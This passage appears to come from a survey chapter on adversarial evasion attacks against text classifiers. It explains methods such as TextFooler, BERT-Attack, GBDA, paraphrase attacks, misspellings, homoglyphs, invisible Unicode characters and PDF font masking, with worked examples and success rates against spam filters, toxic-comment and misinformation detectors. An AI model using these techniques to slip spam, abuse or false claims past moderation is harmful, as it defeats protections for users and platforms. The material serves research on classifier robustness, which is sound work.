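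This reading is a guess about what would happen if the small step continued all the way to A. The classifier has not yet seen the text with A, so the attacker still has to make the replacement and check the label. Sato and colleagues did this by finding the word with the largest shift and replacing it with the word it had moved towards. Changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" made their classifier label a damning review as positive. In another example, which reads less naturally, "The essence of this film" became "The essence from THIS film".

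Restricting movement to real words doesn't protect the meaning. In one positive review, the method pushed "better" towards "worse". The two words are close in the embedding space, but the swap could make a negative label correct. Still, the older method, which lacked the restriction, gave suggestions that were hard to interpret. When it changed "practise" in one sentence, the closest match was the misspelling "UNFORTUNETELY".

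Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, tightened the restriction with a method they call sparse projected gradient descent. It moves each word towards only one neighbour, the one whose direction best matches the gradient, and then discards all but the largest moves. In the example, the calculated step of 0.2 becomes a step of 0.19 straight towards A. Discarding the small moves keeps most of the text unchanged, but Barham and Feizi got their best results by discarding 75% of the moves, which still leaves about 60 words to change in an average review of about 240 words.

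Barham and Feizi measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds a text more predictable. The original reviews scored 117.93, those altered by the new method 119.02, and those altered by iAdvT-Text 123.86. These figures seem to describe the shifted embeddings, not finished sentences. Barham and Feizi also note that, with the best settings for all three methods, the shifted points usually still lie closest to the original words. The small rise in perplexity is therefore little evidence of how a review would read after the replacements.

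Both methods were also designed to train better classifiers rather than to attack them, and the difficult inputs used for training need not be texts. On film reviews, training with iAdvT-Text reduced the classifier's error rate from 7.05% to 6.08%. Neither paper gives an attack success rate for finished texts, so their examples show that such attacks exist but not how often they work.

### Sampling from a distribution over words

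*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces GBDA, an attack that gives every word in the vocabulary a probability at each position in the text. It adjusts these probabilities in small steps, because the words themselves can't change smoothly.

To compute a gradient, the attack feeds the classifier the average embedding under these probabilities. Suppose the current word has a probability of 0.8, and A and B have 0.1 each. The average is

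0.8 · (1, 0) + 0.1 · (0, 1) + 0.1 · (1, 0.5) = (0.9, 0.15).

This is close to the point the rounding attack reached, and no word lies there. Rounding would again return the current word, but drawing a word at random gives A or B one time in five. As the optimisation continues, it shifts probability towards the words that raise the classifier's error. The attacker then draws complete texts until the classifier gets one wrong.

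An average can fool the classifier even if none of the words in it would. GBDA reduces this risk with Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores behind the probabilities and divides the sums by a temperature T. A high temperature gives a broad mixture of words, and as T approaches zero the mixture approaches a single randomly drawn word. The attack can then optimise on points closer to real words while keeping the calculation smooth enough to have a gradient.

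The attack minimises the sum of three terms:

adversarial loss + λ₁ · (language-model loss) + λ₂ · (1 − similarity).

The adversarial loss falls as the classifier becomes more wrong. The language-model loss is high for improbable word sequences, which discourages gibberish. Similarity is measured with BERTScore, which compares the words of the two texts through embeddings that depend on context. The attacker sets the weights of the language-model and similarity terms with λ₁ and λ₂. Because these terms are only penalties, the attack can still produce an awkward or unfaithful text if doing so lowers the rest of the loss enough.

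The authors attacked 1,000 texts per task and drew up to 100 samples for each. These are their results for classifiers built on BERT:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| news topics (AG News) | 95.1% | 2.5% |
| encyclopaedia categories (DBPedia) | 99.2% | 7.1% |
| business reviews (Yelp) | 97.3% | 4.7% |
| film reviews (IMDB) | 93.0% | 3.0% |

The results date from 2021, and the targets were small by current standards. The attack took about 20 seconds per text.

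An attacker can also use the samples against a classifier whose gradients they can't compute. Guo and colleagues optimised the probabilities on GPT-2, an early language model, and tried the samples on BERT classifiers that returned only a label. Accuracy on news topics fell to 8.8% after an average of 107 attempts per text.

The language-model term makes the altered text more fluent. One news story reported that the European Commission was about to approve accession talks with Turkey. Without the term, the altered story contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With it, the Commission became the "eurozone Union" and the talks were with Barcelona. The classifier labelled this second version business instead of world news. Its words are real and in grammatical order, but anyone who follows the news would notice that EU accession talks with a Spanish city make no sense.

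In another example, the classifier's new answer is arguably correct. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the first sentence said that pesticide concentrations should not exceed the official limits where these are available. The second originally read "There is no assigned value", which the classifier correctly labelled a contradiction. GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", and the classifier then labelled the second sentence as following from the first. The evaluation checked only that each sample got the wrong label and did not filter out unnatural ones, so an unknown share of the reported successes may also be arguably correct answers.

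GBDA chooses tokens, but the classifier receives ordinary text and splits it into tokens again, sometimes differently. For example, the attack might choose "jui" and "cy", but the tokeniser might split "juicy" into "juic" and "y", so the classifier would use different embeddings from those the attacker had planned. This affected about 2% of tokens. All the accuracy figures were calculated after splitting the text again, so the results in the table account for these changes. An attacker can also keep drawing samples until the text splits as intended.

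GBDA can only replace tokens, not add or remove them, which rules out most paraphrases. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) avoids this limit by training an encoder that turns a text into a vector and a decoder that turns the vector back into text. The attacker takes one FGSM step from the vector and decodes the result. This avoids rounding to a nearest word, and the new text can differ in structure from the original. However, only the small step and the decoder's quality keep the new text close to the original. Barham and Feizi warned in 2019 that such networks reproduce long texts badly, and some of the film reviews in their data run to more than 2,000 words.

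### Inserting words to change TF-IDF weights

TF-IDF classifiers have no embeddings to shift, but an attacker can calculate a change to an email's vector of TF-IDF weights and then insert words that produce it. Wang and colleagues (2021) and Cheng and colleagues (2022) attacked spam filters this way. The approach suits TF-IDF classifiers because they usually ignore word order, so an inserted word has the same effect anywhere in the email.

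An invented filter gives "free" a weight of 1.2, "prize" 1.5 and "meeting" −2.0, adds a constant of −1.0, and labels an email spam if the total is above zero. For simplicity, all words are equally rare. An email with one "free" and one "prize" has the vector (0.71, 0.71, 0) and scores 0.91.

The attacker calculates that raising the third number to 0.5 would lower the score to −0.09. No email has the resulting vector, (0.71, 0.71, 0.5), because its length is not 1. Inserting "meeting" once instead gives (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), which scores −0.60. The score falls further than the attacker planned because the insertion also reduces the share of the two spam words, a side-effect feature that happens to help.

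But insertion can't produce every change. It shrinks all existing weights by the same factor, so the weights of "free" and "prize" stay equal no matter how many other words the attacker adds. If the calculated change lowers only the weight of "prize", the attacker has to edit or remove that word.

Longer emails also need more insertions. If S is the sum of the squared TF-IDF values of the other words before scaling, then to give a new word the weight v, the attacker has to insert it about

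v · √(S / (1 − v²)) / idf

times, where idf is the word's rarity factor. In the short email S is 2, and a weight of 0.5 takes 0.8 copies, which means one. In an email with fifty different other words of the same rarity, it takes 4.1 copies, so the attacker has to insert "meeting" five times.

A success rate calculated on the altered vectors can therefore be higher or lower than the rate for real emails. To measure the rate for real emails, a researcher has to insert the words, compute the vector of the finished email and run the filter again.

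Inserting words does little to change the meaning, since the original message remains intact and a recipient can still see the offer. Plausibility is harder to preserve. Five loose copies of "meeting" at the end of a prize notification look like tampering. The attacker can write sentences around them, but every sentence adds other words with their own weights, and a prize notification that goes on to discuss five meetings still looks strange.

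## Searching directly over word edits and rewritten sentences

In a problem-driven search, the attacker edits the text itself and queries the classifier with each new version, so the attacker never has to convert vectors back into words.

### Adding good words to spam

In 2005, Lowd and Meek studied the good-word attack on spam filters, an early attack of this kind. The spammer keeps the advertisement and adds words typical of ordinary mail. The invented filter from earlier gave "claim your free prize now" a score of 1.9. If it also gives "agenda" a weight of −0.7, "Tuesday" −0.5 and "minutes" −0.8, adding all three lowers the score to −0.1, and the message gets through.

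The spammer can't see these weights. In a passive attack, they guess which words are common in ordinary mail. In an active attack, they test candidate words by adding them one at a time to a message that the filter barely labels as spam. Any word that changes the label must have a negative weight. Lowd and Meek found that adding 150 or fewer guessed words got half of the blocked spam past either of two types of filter. With test queries, 30 words were enough.

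The same list of good words works for many messages because such a filter gives a word much the same weight wherever it appears. In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the rest of the text, so an attacker usually has to query the classifier again for each document. Thirty unconnected words at the end of an advertisement are also easy to notice, and later attacks mostly try to change fewer words and fit them into the sentence.

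### Four components of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, break these later attacks down into four components:

- a goal, such as any wrong label or one particular wrong label;
- a transformation, which proposes edits, for example from a thesaurus;
- constraints, which reject some of the proposals, for example because the part of speech has changed;
- a search method, which decides which edits to try and which to keep.

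The transformation and the constraints correspond to Pierazzi and colleagues' available edits 𝒯 and conditions Γ. Here, however, all the constraints are automatic checks, such as a grammar checker or a similarity score.

TextAttack presents a Python library of the same name that contains 16 published attacks. Half of them use the same search method, which ranks the words by importance and then changes them one at a time. Many attacks differ from earlier ones in only one or two components.

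### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), is the usual baseline for later attacks. It is a black-box attack that needs the classifier to return probabilities.

The attack first measures how much each word matters. It deletes the words one at a time and records how far the probability of the correct label Y falls:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w).

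If deleting a word changes the label, the attack also adds the rise in the new label's probability to that word's score, which moves the word up the ranking. It then removes stop words from the list because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

TextFooler starts with the most important word and collects up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space. In ordinary embeddings, these would include opposites such as "fast" and "slow", which appear in similar sentences. TextFooler therefore uses counter-fitted embeddings, which Roth and colleagues explain are adjusted after training to push synonyms together and other related words apart. The attack drops candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word. It also drops those that make the whole text too different from the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a text into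 a single vector.

Finally, the attack submits the text to the classifier with each remaining candidate in turn. If some candidates change the label, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that most reduces the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

Suppose an invented classifier gives "a gripping film with a superb cast" a probability of 0.92 of being positive. Deleting "superb" lowers this to 0.55 and deleting "gripping" to 0.71, while the other words hardly matter. The attack therefore starts with "superb":

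| Word | Candidate | Probability of "positive" | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb | excellent | 0.90 | reject |
| superb | magnificent | 0.74 | reject |
| superb | splendid | 0.66 | keep and continue |
| gripping | exciting | 0.60 | reject |
| gripping | riveting | 0.47 | keep and stop |
| gripping | absorbing | 0.44 | reject |

The classifier now labels "a riveting film with a splendid cast" negative. "Absorbing" would have lowered the probability further, but "riveting" keeps the text closer to the original. The attack took 14 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and six for the candidates.

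Jin and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 texts per task. These are the results for BERT classifiers, where similarity is the cosine between the encoder's vectors for the original and altered texts:

| Texts | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Similarity | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| film-review sentences | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 0.65 | 166 |
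| news stories | 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 | 357 |
| business reviews | 152 words | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 0.74 | 827 |
| long film reviews | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.86 | 1,134 |
| real and fake news articles | 885 words | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 | 4,403 |

The attack needs about five to eight queries per word of text. Much of its success comes from ranking the words. Changing the same share of words in the film-review sentences, but picking them at random, lowered accuracy only to 68.3%.

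The 19.3% accuracy for fake news overstates what someone spreading false stories could achieve, because it covers both real and fake articles. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier call a real article fake, but much harder to make it call a fake article real, which is what such an attacker needs.

Many of the awkward replacements arise because each word has only one vector, whatever its meaning in the sentence. For example, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Show" can mean "prove", so its vector is close to that of "testify", and the part-of-speech check didn't catch the error because both words are verbs.

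### Searching for better combinations

TextFooler never undoes a swap. In the film example, "splendid" might have become unnecessary once "riveting" was in place, but the attack doesn't check. It can also miss two swaps that have little effect separately but change the label together.

Genetic search, which Alzantot and colleagues applied to text in 2018, keeps a population of altered texts, each of which starts as the original with one word swapped. In every round, the search pairs up texts, favouring those that come closest to the wrong label. It combines each pair by taking each word at random from one text or the other, then swaps another word in the result. For example, "a riveting film with a superb cast" and "a gripping film with a splendid cast" can produce "a riveting film with a splendid cast".

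In 2020, Zang and colleagues used particle-swarm search, which also keeps many versions of the text, but moves each one towards its own best form so far and the best form any version has reached by copying some of their words. The search can replace a word with another that has the same sememes, or basic units of meaning, in the HowNet database.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* that these searches change too many words because their only goal is to fool the classifier. Their attack, HydraText, scores each version of the text on how close it comes to fooling the classifier, how few words it changes and how similar the whole text remains to the original. One version beats another if it is at least as good on the first two scores and better on at least one of them, and similarity is used only to break ties.

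HydraText gives all versions that fool the classifier the same first score. A success with two changed words therefore beats one with three, even if the classifier is more confident in its mistake on the three-word version. The search starts from the original text and keeps at most one version for each number of changed words. In each round it picks one of these at random and tries three edits: replacing another word, restoring an original word, and exchanging one replacement for another. It can therefore keep looking for a smaller set of replacements after finding one that works.

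Liu and colleagues compared HydraText with four other attacks on the same BERT news classifier. The simplest of the four, PWWS, ranks words much as TextFooler does and takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PWWS | 47.0% | 15.3% | 0.494 | 72 |
| TextFooler | 57.5% | 12.9% | 0.647 | 338 |
| genetic search | 34.8% | 12.8% | 0.585 | 4,326 |
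| particle swarm | 66.4% | 13.6% | 0.605 | 5,126 |
| HydraText | 75.0% | 11.7% | 0.676 | 1,357 |

TextFooler does much worse here than in the tests by Jin and colleagues, where the fall in accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5% is a success rate of about 87%. The main reason is probably that Liu and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than a quarter of the words. TextFooler had changed 22.0% of the words in news stories on average, so many of its texts must have gone over the limit.

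A larger search doesn't guarantee a better result. Liu and colleagues' genetic baseline used almost 13 times as many queries as TextFooler and succeeded less often, although they say that evolutionary searches generally outperform simple greedy ones. The comparison between HydraText and particle-swarm search is the most informative, because both use sememes to find replacement words. HydraText succeeded more often, changed fewer words and used about a quarter as many queries, probably because of its search method.

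HydraText's texts also had a lower perplexity under GPT-2 (219) than those of the other attacks (355 to 387), although its search doesn't aim for low perplexity. In a film-review sentence about *Big Bad Love*, HydraText changed "a solid performance" to "a dependable performance", while particle-swarm search produced "a much performance".

A second version of HydraText works when the classifier returns only a label. The label doesn't show how close a failed attempt came, so the method treats texts with more changed words as closer to success. On the same news stories, it succeeded in 96.3% of cases, with 3,804 queries on average. Seeing less of the classifier's output can't be an advantage in itself, but this version took its replacements from lists of synonyms instead of sememes, and the choice of list may matter as much as the search.

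### Letting a language model propose the words

A fixed list of synonyms ignores the sentence in which a word appears. Many later attacks therefore use a masked language model such as BERT, which was trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. According to Roth and colleagues, the model's proposals suit the context and rarely include unusual words, which tend to look suspicious. However, the search is slower, and the attacker can't reuse proposals between documents.

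A word that fits the context may still have the wrong meaning. If the attacker hides "good" in "the food was good", the model may well predict "bad". *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reduces this risk by leaving the word visible. It gives BERT the complete sentence and takes the most probable words at each position, which tend to resemble the word already there. This also requires only one run of BERT per text. BERT can still output opposites, so for sentiment tasks the attack removes them with a dictionary. To rank the words in the original text, the attack hides each one from the classifier instead of deleting it.

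BERT-Attack lowered the accuracy of BERT classifiers slightly further than TextFooler did on all four classification tasks, with fewer edits and queries. On the 885-word news articles, it changed 1.1% of the words, about ten, and used 1,558 queries, while TextFooler changed more than a hundred words and used 4,403 queries. On the shorter news stories, BERT-Attack still changed 15.4% of the words, and similarity was only 0.63.

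*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the word before generating replacements, then filters out bad ones with a part-of-speech check and a sentence-similarity threshold. It can also insert a word by placing the hidden position beside an existing word. Using both replacement and insertion, it changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises". The new sentence is fluent and more favourable than the original, but the classifier labelled it negative. TextFooler changed the same sentence to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises".

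On business reviews, a BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 31% when the attack could only replace words, to 25% when it could only insert them, and to 12% when it could do both at the same position. The insertion-only attack left every original word in place, so similarity stayed at 0.94. Keeping the original words raises the similarity score even where the added words are clumsy.

When it only replaced words, BAE was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of seven tasks. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that a BERT model's proposals have little effect on a classifier built from the same model. That is probably not the reason, because BERT-Attack also uses BERT against BERT classifiers and did better than TextFooler. BAE's weaker results may instead come from its different way of proposing words or from stricter filters.

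Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler reduced a recurrent network's accuracy on film-review sentences to 3.1%. Garg and Ramakrishnan used the same collection of reviews and the same type of network, but in their tests TextFooler reduced accuracy only to 25.49%. They required a similarity of at least 0.8, which may account for much of the gap. They also found TextFooler about as strong as their own attack, BAE, against such a network. However, when Morris and colleagues tested both attacks on a recurrent network with an initial accuracy of 77.3%, TextFooler reduced it to 2.2% and BAE to 25.5%.

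CLARE, from *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), adds a third kind of edit. Besides replacing and inserting words, it can merge two neighbouring words into one:

merge(x, i) = x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ z xᵢ₊₂ … xₙ.

CLARE's merge edit replaces two adjacent words, xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁, with one new word z, so "very good" could become "great". For each position and kind of edit, a masked language model proposes words, a similarity function filters them, and the attack selects the word that makes the correct label least probable. It then sets the order in which to apply these edits. Because the text can grow or shrink, CLARE can produce paraphrases that one-for-one swaps can't, but it still works on only one or two words at a time.

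### Rewriting whole sentences

An attacker can also rewrite a whole sentence with a different grammatical structure. In 2018, Iyyer and colleagues trained a network that takes a sentence and an outline of a grammatical structure, and generates a paraphrase with that structure. They obtained training examples by machine-translating text into English and pairing the result with the human-written English version. The attacker requests several structures for the same sentence and checks whether any of the paraphrases changes the classifier's label.

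For instance, "The acting is superb, though the plot drags" can be reordered as "Though the plot drags, the acting is superb" without replacing any words. A bag-of-words classifier would compute the same vector for both, but a network that processes words in order may treat them differently.

Large language models have made such rewriting much easier. TREPAT (Przybyła et al., 2024) uses them to attack classifiers that detect propaganda, false claims, rumours and partisan news. It prompts a language model to reword the text, using instructions from tasks meant to preserve meaning, such as simplifying a text or changing its style. It then splits the differences between the original and the reworded text into small changes and tries combinations of them until the classifier changes its decision.

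TREPAT searches over word edits taken from a language model's fluent rewrite. Suppose the model rewrites "Scientists have confirmed that coffee cures colds" as "Researchers now say that coffee can cure a cold". The program can separate this into three edits: "scientists" to "researchers", "have confirmed" to "now say", and "cures colds" to "can cure a cold". If the first is enough to fool the classifier, the attacker can leave the rest of the claim alone. In tests that limited the number of queries, as a real moderation system might, TREPAT's advantage over older attacks was largest on long news articles, which have too many possible single edits to test them all.

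The example also shows how a rewrite can spoil an attack. "Now say" is weaker than "have confirmed". If the language model weakens the claim further, to "Some researchers think that coffee may ease a cold", the sentence may no longer be false, and it no longer makes the claim the attacker wanted to spread.

*Fight Poison with Poison* applies rewriting to a different target, programs that detect machine-generated text. In this 2026 paper, Duan, Zhou and Li build an attacker in order to train a better detector, called REACT. The attacker sees only the detector's label and works as follows:

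1. It trains a surrogate, a second detector that imitates the labels of the first, and uses it to estimate how machine-like each text in a collection is.
2. It picks the most human-like and the most machine-like text from the collection.
3. It gives both to a language model together with the passage it wants to disguise, the first as a style to imitate and the second as a style to avoid.
4. It submits the rewrite to the real detector, updates the surrogate with the answer, and adds the rewrite to the collection.

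A convincing rewrite can serve as the example for later ones. Each rewrite takes one query, whereas TextFooler needs over a hundred for a film-review sentence. These counts are not directly comparable, because one rewrite may fail and the attacker also has to run the language model.

When Duan and colleagues trained existing detectors on small samples from one collection, an earlier rewriting attack called Humanize reduced their performance almost to guessing. But some of these detectors were right on only 60% to 70% of the unaltered texts, so a small drop was enough to bring them near that level. On average, four attacks fooled REACT's own detector in 10.04% of attempts, 3.66 percentage points less than the best earlier detectors.

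The correct label is unusually easy to preserve in this task because a machine-written passage is still machine-written after another machine rewrites it, even if the rewrite drops half the content. The attack chooses examples and trains the surrogate without checking whether the meaning has survived, so preserving the meaning depends on the language model and its instructions. An attacker who disguises a false news story this way can't count on the label staying correct.

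### Why edit distance stops working

Word swaps and rewrites tend to fail in different ways. A swap leaves most of the text untouched, so the facts and the order of the argument usually survive, but one wrong word can sound out of place, as "testify" does. A rewrite rarely contains such a word, but it can introduce faults throughout the text. It may weaken a claim, drop a detail, or make an angry customer sound formal and impersonal. A reader who sees only the new version may not notice these changes.

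For word swaps, the number of changed words is at least a rough guide to the damage. Jin and colleagues found that it tracked the sentence encoder's similarity score closely across their classification tests. For rewrites, it can be badly misleading:

| Version | Words in common with the original, in order | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The service was slow but the food was worth it | all 10 | original |
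| The service was slow but the food wasn't worth it | 9 of 10 | reversed |
| We waited ages, though dinner made up for that | none | much the same |

An edit budget of two words would allow the second version and rule out the third, much as a norm ball would in feature space. An attacker who rewrites sentences therefore needs another way to measure how well the meaning is preserved.

The choice of measure also affects which kind of attack scores higher. BODEGA, a framework that Przybyła and colleagues built in 2023 for testing misinformation classifiers, multiplies three numbers. The first is 1 if the attack changes the label and 0 if it doesn't, the second estimates how much of the meaning remains, and the third falls as more characters are edited. Suppose a word swap scores 0.80 for meaning and 0.94 for characters, while a rewrite scores 0.90 for meaning and 0.40 for characters. If both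 change the label, the swap gets 0.75 and the rewrite 0.36, even though the rewrite keeps more of the meaning. The CheckThat! evaluation of 2024 ranked attacks by this score, which gave entrants a reason to prefer small edits. The organisers also had people judge whether the altered texts kept their meaning.

### Hiding the author instead of the message

Evasion can also protect the person who writes the text. Advertisers or stalkers can train classifiers to infer a user's age, gender or location from posts. *Adversary for Social Good* (Li, Chen and Wu, 2022) presents Adv4SG, which alters a post before publication so that such a classifier gets the attribute wrong.

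The program can't query the target classifier, so it trains its own and searches for texts that fool it, which may also fool other classifiers. Its genetic search picks important words more often than unimportant ones and replaces them with synonyms or small misspellings. On tweets labelled by gender, adding misspellings to a plain genetic search raised the success rate from 55.84% to 71.73%.

Li, Chen and Wu require the altered text to be grammatical and readable because the user will publish it. They rule out garbled text and words containing symbols, but accept small misspellings, since people on social media are used to them. A misspelling in a job application would count against the writer, so plausibility depends on where the text appears. One of the paper's examples changes "lack" to "l@ck", which seems to break the rule against symbols.

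The complete program succeeded on 97.40% of the tweets it tried for location, 74.03% of those it tried for gender, and 82.28% of blog posts for age. It changed fewer than two words per tweet on average. Accuracy in guessing a tweeter's gender fell from 62.25% to 18.42%.

For an attribute with two values, however, such low accuracy is a weakness. An observer who knew that everyone used the program could reverse the classifier's answers and be right about 82% of the time, more often than on unaltered tweets. In practice the observer would probably use a different classifier. Three other networks misclassified between 43% and 51% of the tweets altered to hide gender from the first one. That is close to guessing, the best protection a two-valued attribute can have. But the first network misclassified 38% of the unaltered tweets, so the edits may have added only a little to the protection these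 users already had.

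## Misspellings, lookalike characters and hidden text

Word swaps and rewrites change what a person reads. An attacker can also edit single characters, which changes the classifier's input but leaves the text almost the same to a reader.

In the spam example, deleting "free" and "prize" got the message past the filter but left "claim your now". If the filter ignores words outside its vocabulary, misspelling the two words instead, as in "claim your fre pirze now", produces the same vector and the same score of −0.8, but people can still read the offer.

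The table applies six kinds of edit to the two words, roughly from the most visible to the least:

| Edit | What the reader sees | What a word-count filter finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| typing errors | fre pirze | two unknown words |
| misspellings copied from real users | freee priize | two unknown words |
| lookalike letters from another alphabet | free prize | two unknown words |
| invisible characters inside the words | free prize | "fr", "ee", "pri", "ze" |
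| characters that reverse the display order | free prize | "ezirp", "eerf" |
| a PDF font with exchanged letters | free prize | any words the author chose |

A neural network's tokeniser may instead split the misspelling "pirze" into "pi", "rz" and "e", whose vectors have little to do with prizes. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), on attacks against fact-checking programs, explains that unfamiliar characters become either wrong word pieces or a generic "unknown" token. In its experiments, the damaging edits found by an automatic search often changed names and main verbs, which a program needs to find evidence about a claim.

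Such an edit is more useful to the attacker if it survives text cleaning, as the preprocessing condition in the formal account requires. Deniability also helps, meaning that the author can pass off the edit as an honest mistake if somebody finds it.

### Typing errors

Like TextFooler, DeepWordBug (Gao et al., 2018) targets the words that most affect the classifier's output, but it misspells them by swapping two letters or by replacing, deleting or inserting one. TextBugger, published the same year, also tries inserting a space, replacing a letter with a similar-looking character such as "0" for "o", and replacing the whole word with a near neighbour.

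Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tried edits of this kind on 300 spam text messages. They changed at most one character per word, and only in words from a list of 500 common in spam. They left links and phone numbers alone, since a misspelled link would no longer work. Mezo, the best of three spam-filtering phone apps, caught 89.6% of the original messages, but only 47.3% when the words contained an extra space and between 59.4% and 72.5% after the other visible edits. The extra space was the most damaging visible edit for all three apps. It is also hard to correct, because a program that checks the spelling of each word separately may not rejoin "pr" and "ize".

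The effect depends heavily on the classifier. A bag-of-words classifier that Salman and colleagues trained themselves fell from 76.8% to between 10.5% and 18.1%, which is consistent with misspelled words dropping out of the vector. Their BERT classifier still caught at least 94.1% of the messages. One published model improved from 78.3% to between 80.4% and 89.0%, perhaps because spam often contains odd spellings and the model had learned to treat them as evidence of spam.

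Typing errors can also damage the meaning. Turning "dumb" into "dub" produces a different word, so the reader has to guess which one the writer meant.

### Misspellings copied from real users

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected misspellings that people had actually written, instead of generating them by rule. Their attack, ANTHRO, works as follows:

1. It gathers more than 18 million sentences from online comments, search queries and similar sources.
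2. It gives every word a code for its sound. The code builds on Soundex, an older system for indexing surnames that keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO's version also reads "0" as "o" and "@" as "a".
3. It groups spellings with the same code, which yields over 600,000 misspellings.
4. To attack a text, it goes through the words in order of importance, as TextFooler does, but its candidates are spellings that share a word's code and differ by only one character, such as "republikan" for "republican".

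The attack altered abusive texts so that classifiers for toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying would label them harmless. It succeeded in 71% to 82% of attempts against BERT and 78% to 93% against RoBERTa, a related network. RoBERTa was the easier target partly because it distinguishes capitals from small letters. Changing "democrats" to "democRATs" alters RoBERTa's input but not BERT's, because the BERT model first converts all text to lower case.

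Le and colleagues then showed people an original comment with two altered versions, one from ANTHRO and one from TextBugger, and asked which kept the meaning better. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, crowd workers gave ANTHRO 0.82 and professional annotators gave it 0.75. When asked which version a human had more likely written, they gave it 0.71 and 0.70, respectively. Each score comes from only about 50 responses. Participants found "stuupid" a more believable error than "sutpid", and some searched Reddit to check whether anyone used a particular spelling.

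### Lookalike characters

In 2019, Eger and colleagues introduced VIPER, an attack that replaces letters with similar-looking characters. It finds replacements by comparing pictures of the characters or their official descriptions, or by adding accents. Some replacements are obvious, such as "ε" for "e". Others are homoglyphs, characters that look the same but have different codes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letters "a". *Stumbling Blocks* (2024) traces the use of homoglyphs in computer security to a 2002 paper by Gabrilovich and Gontmakher.

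*Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (Seth, Stureborg and colleagues, 2023) examines how far an attacker can alter a word before people can no longer read it. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues replaced letters with characters from more than 100 scripts, then showed 150 crowd workers pairs of altered versions of the same word, without the original. The workers chose the more legible version, or answered that both or neither were legible. For the test words, three people judged each pair. All three agreed on 49.1% of the pairs, and two of the three agreed on another 43.6%.

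The number of replaced letters was a poor guide to legibility. Seth and colleagues tried to predict whether a word was legible from the share of letters replaced and how far down the list of lookalikes each replacement came. This gave an F1 score of 0.665, slightly below the 0.677 from calling every word legible. (F1 combines the share of words predicted to be legible that are legible with the share of legible words that the prediction finds.) A network trained on pictures of the words and the workers' judgments reached 0.905. A limit on the number of changed characters is therefore weak evidence that people can still read the text.

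The workers saw each word without the surrounding sentence that would have helped them guess it, so the results probably understate what people can read. The study also excluded words of three letters or fewer, because an altered "man" can look like "ban", which a worker would mark as perfectly legible.

Seth and colleagues used their network to select legible alterations of toxic comments. These alterations reduced a BERT-based classifier's performance more than VIPER's did. VIPER's accents hardly affected the classifier because BERT's tokeniser removes most of them, turning "Ťĥâňk ýôŭ" back into "Thank you".

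### Invisible and reordering characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character its code, includes characters with no visible shape. Some have zero width and control whether neighbouring letters join. Others set the reading direction for languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. An attacker can use these to store letters in one order and display them in another. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) tests such characters in program code. It also tests the backspace character, which can hide a neighbouring character while both stay in the file.

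Criminals used the method before researchers studied it against classifiers. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), a security firm discovered in late 2018 that phishers were getting emails past Microsoft's filters by putting zero-width characters in malicious links. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues then combined invisible characters, homoglyphs, reordering and deletion into a general attack on language software. They report that three insertions could make most models useless, and that the attack also worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google.

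The characters have to reach the reader's device intact. Salman and colleagues sent ten messages for each type of edit from one phone to an Android phone and an iPhone, over ordinary SMS and its successor RCS. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived and displayed correctly, but the sender's messaging app corrupted the reordering characters as the message was written. High success rates for reordering in laboratory tests therefore don't apply to text messages sent this way, although the characters may survive in a file or on a web page.

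Invisible characters and homoglyphs, which readers can't see, lowered the three apps' detection rates more than any visible misspelling did. Mezo's rate fell from 89.6% to 42.6% with invisible characters and to 41.2% with homoglyphs. The other two apps' rates fell from just under 80% to between 40% and 47%.

### Text hidden in a PDF

A PDF stores text as character codes, and its fonts contain the shape to draw for each code, so the code for "a" normally produces an "a". In 2017 Markwood and colleagues described a content-masking attack in which the document's author embeds a font that assigns different shapes to the codes. The reader then sees one word, while a program that extracts the text gets another. The attack can target any service that relies on extracted text, such as search engines, plagiarism checkers and systems that match papers with reviewers.

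A single altered font can only exchange letters consistently, for example by making every "a" look like an "e". An author who wants to mask arbitrary words has to switch between several fonts. Simpler methods add text that readers don't see, such as white letters on a white page.

In the spam example, twenty extra copies of "gift" would get the original message through. In a PDF, the attacker can hide all of them and leave the visible offer intact. The attacker can raise any word's count this way, and can lower it by masking visible copies of the word. Hidden text therefore nearly meets the condition of Theorem 2.

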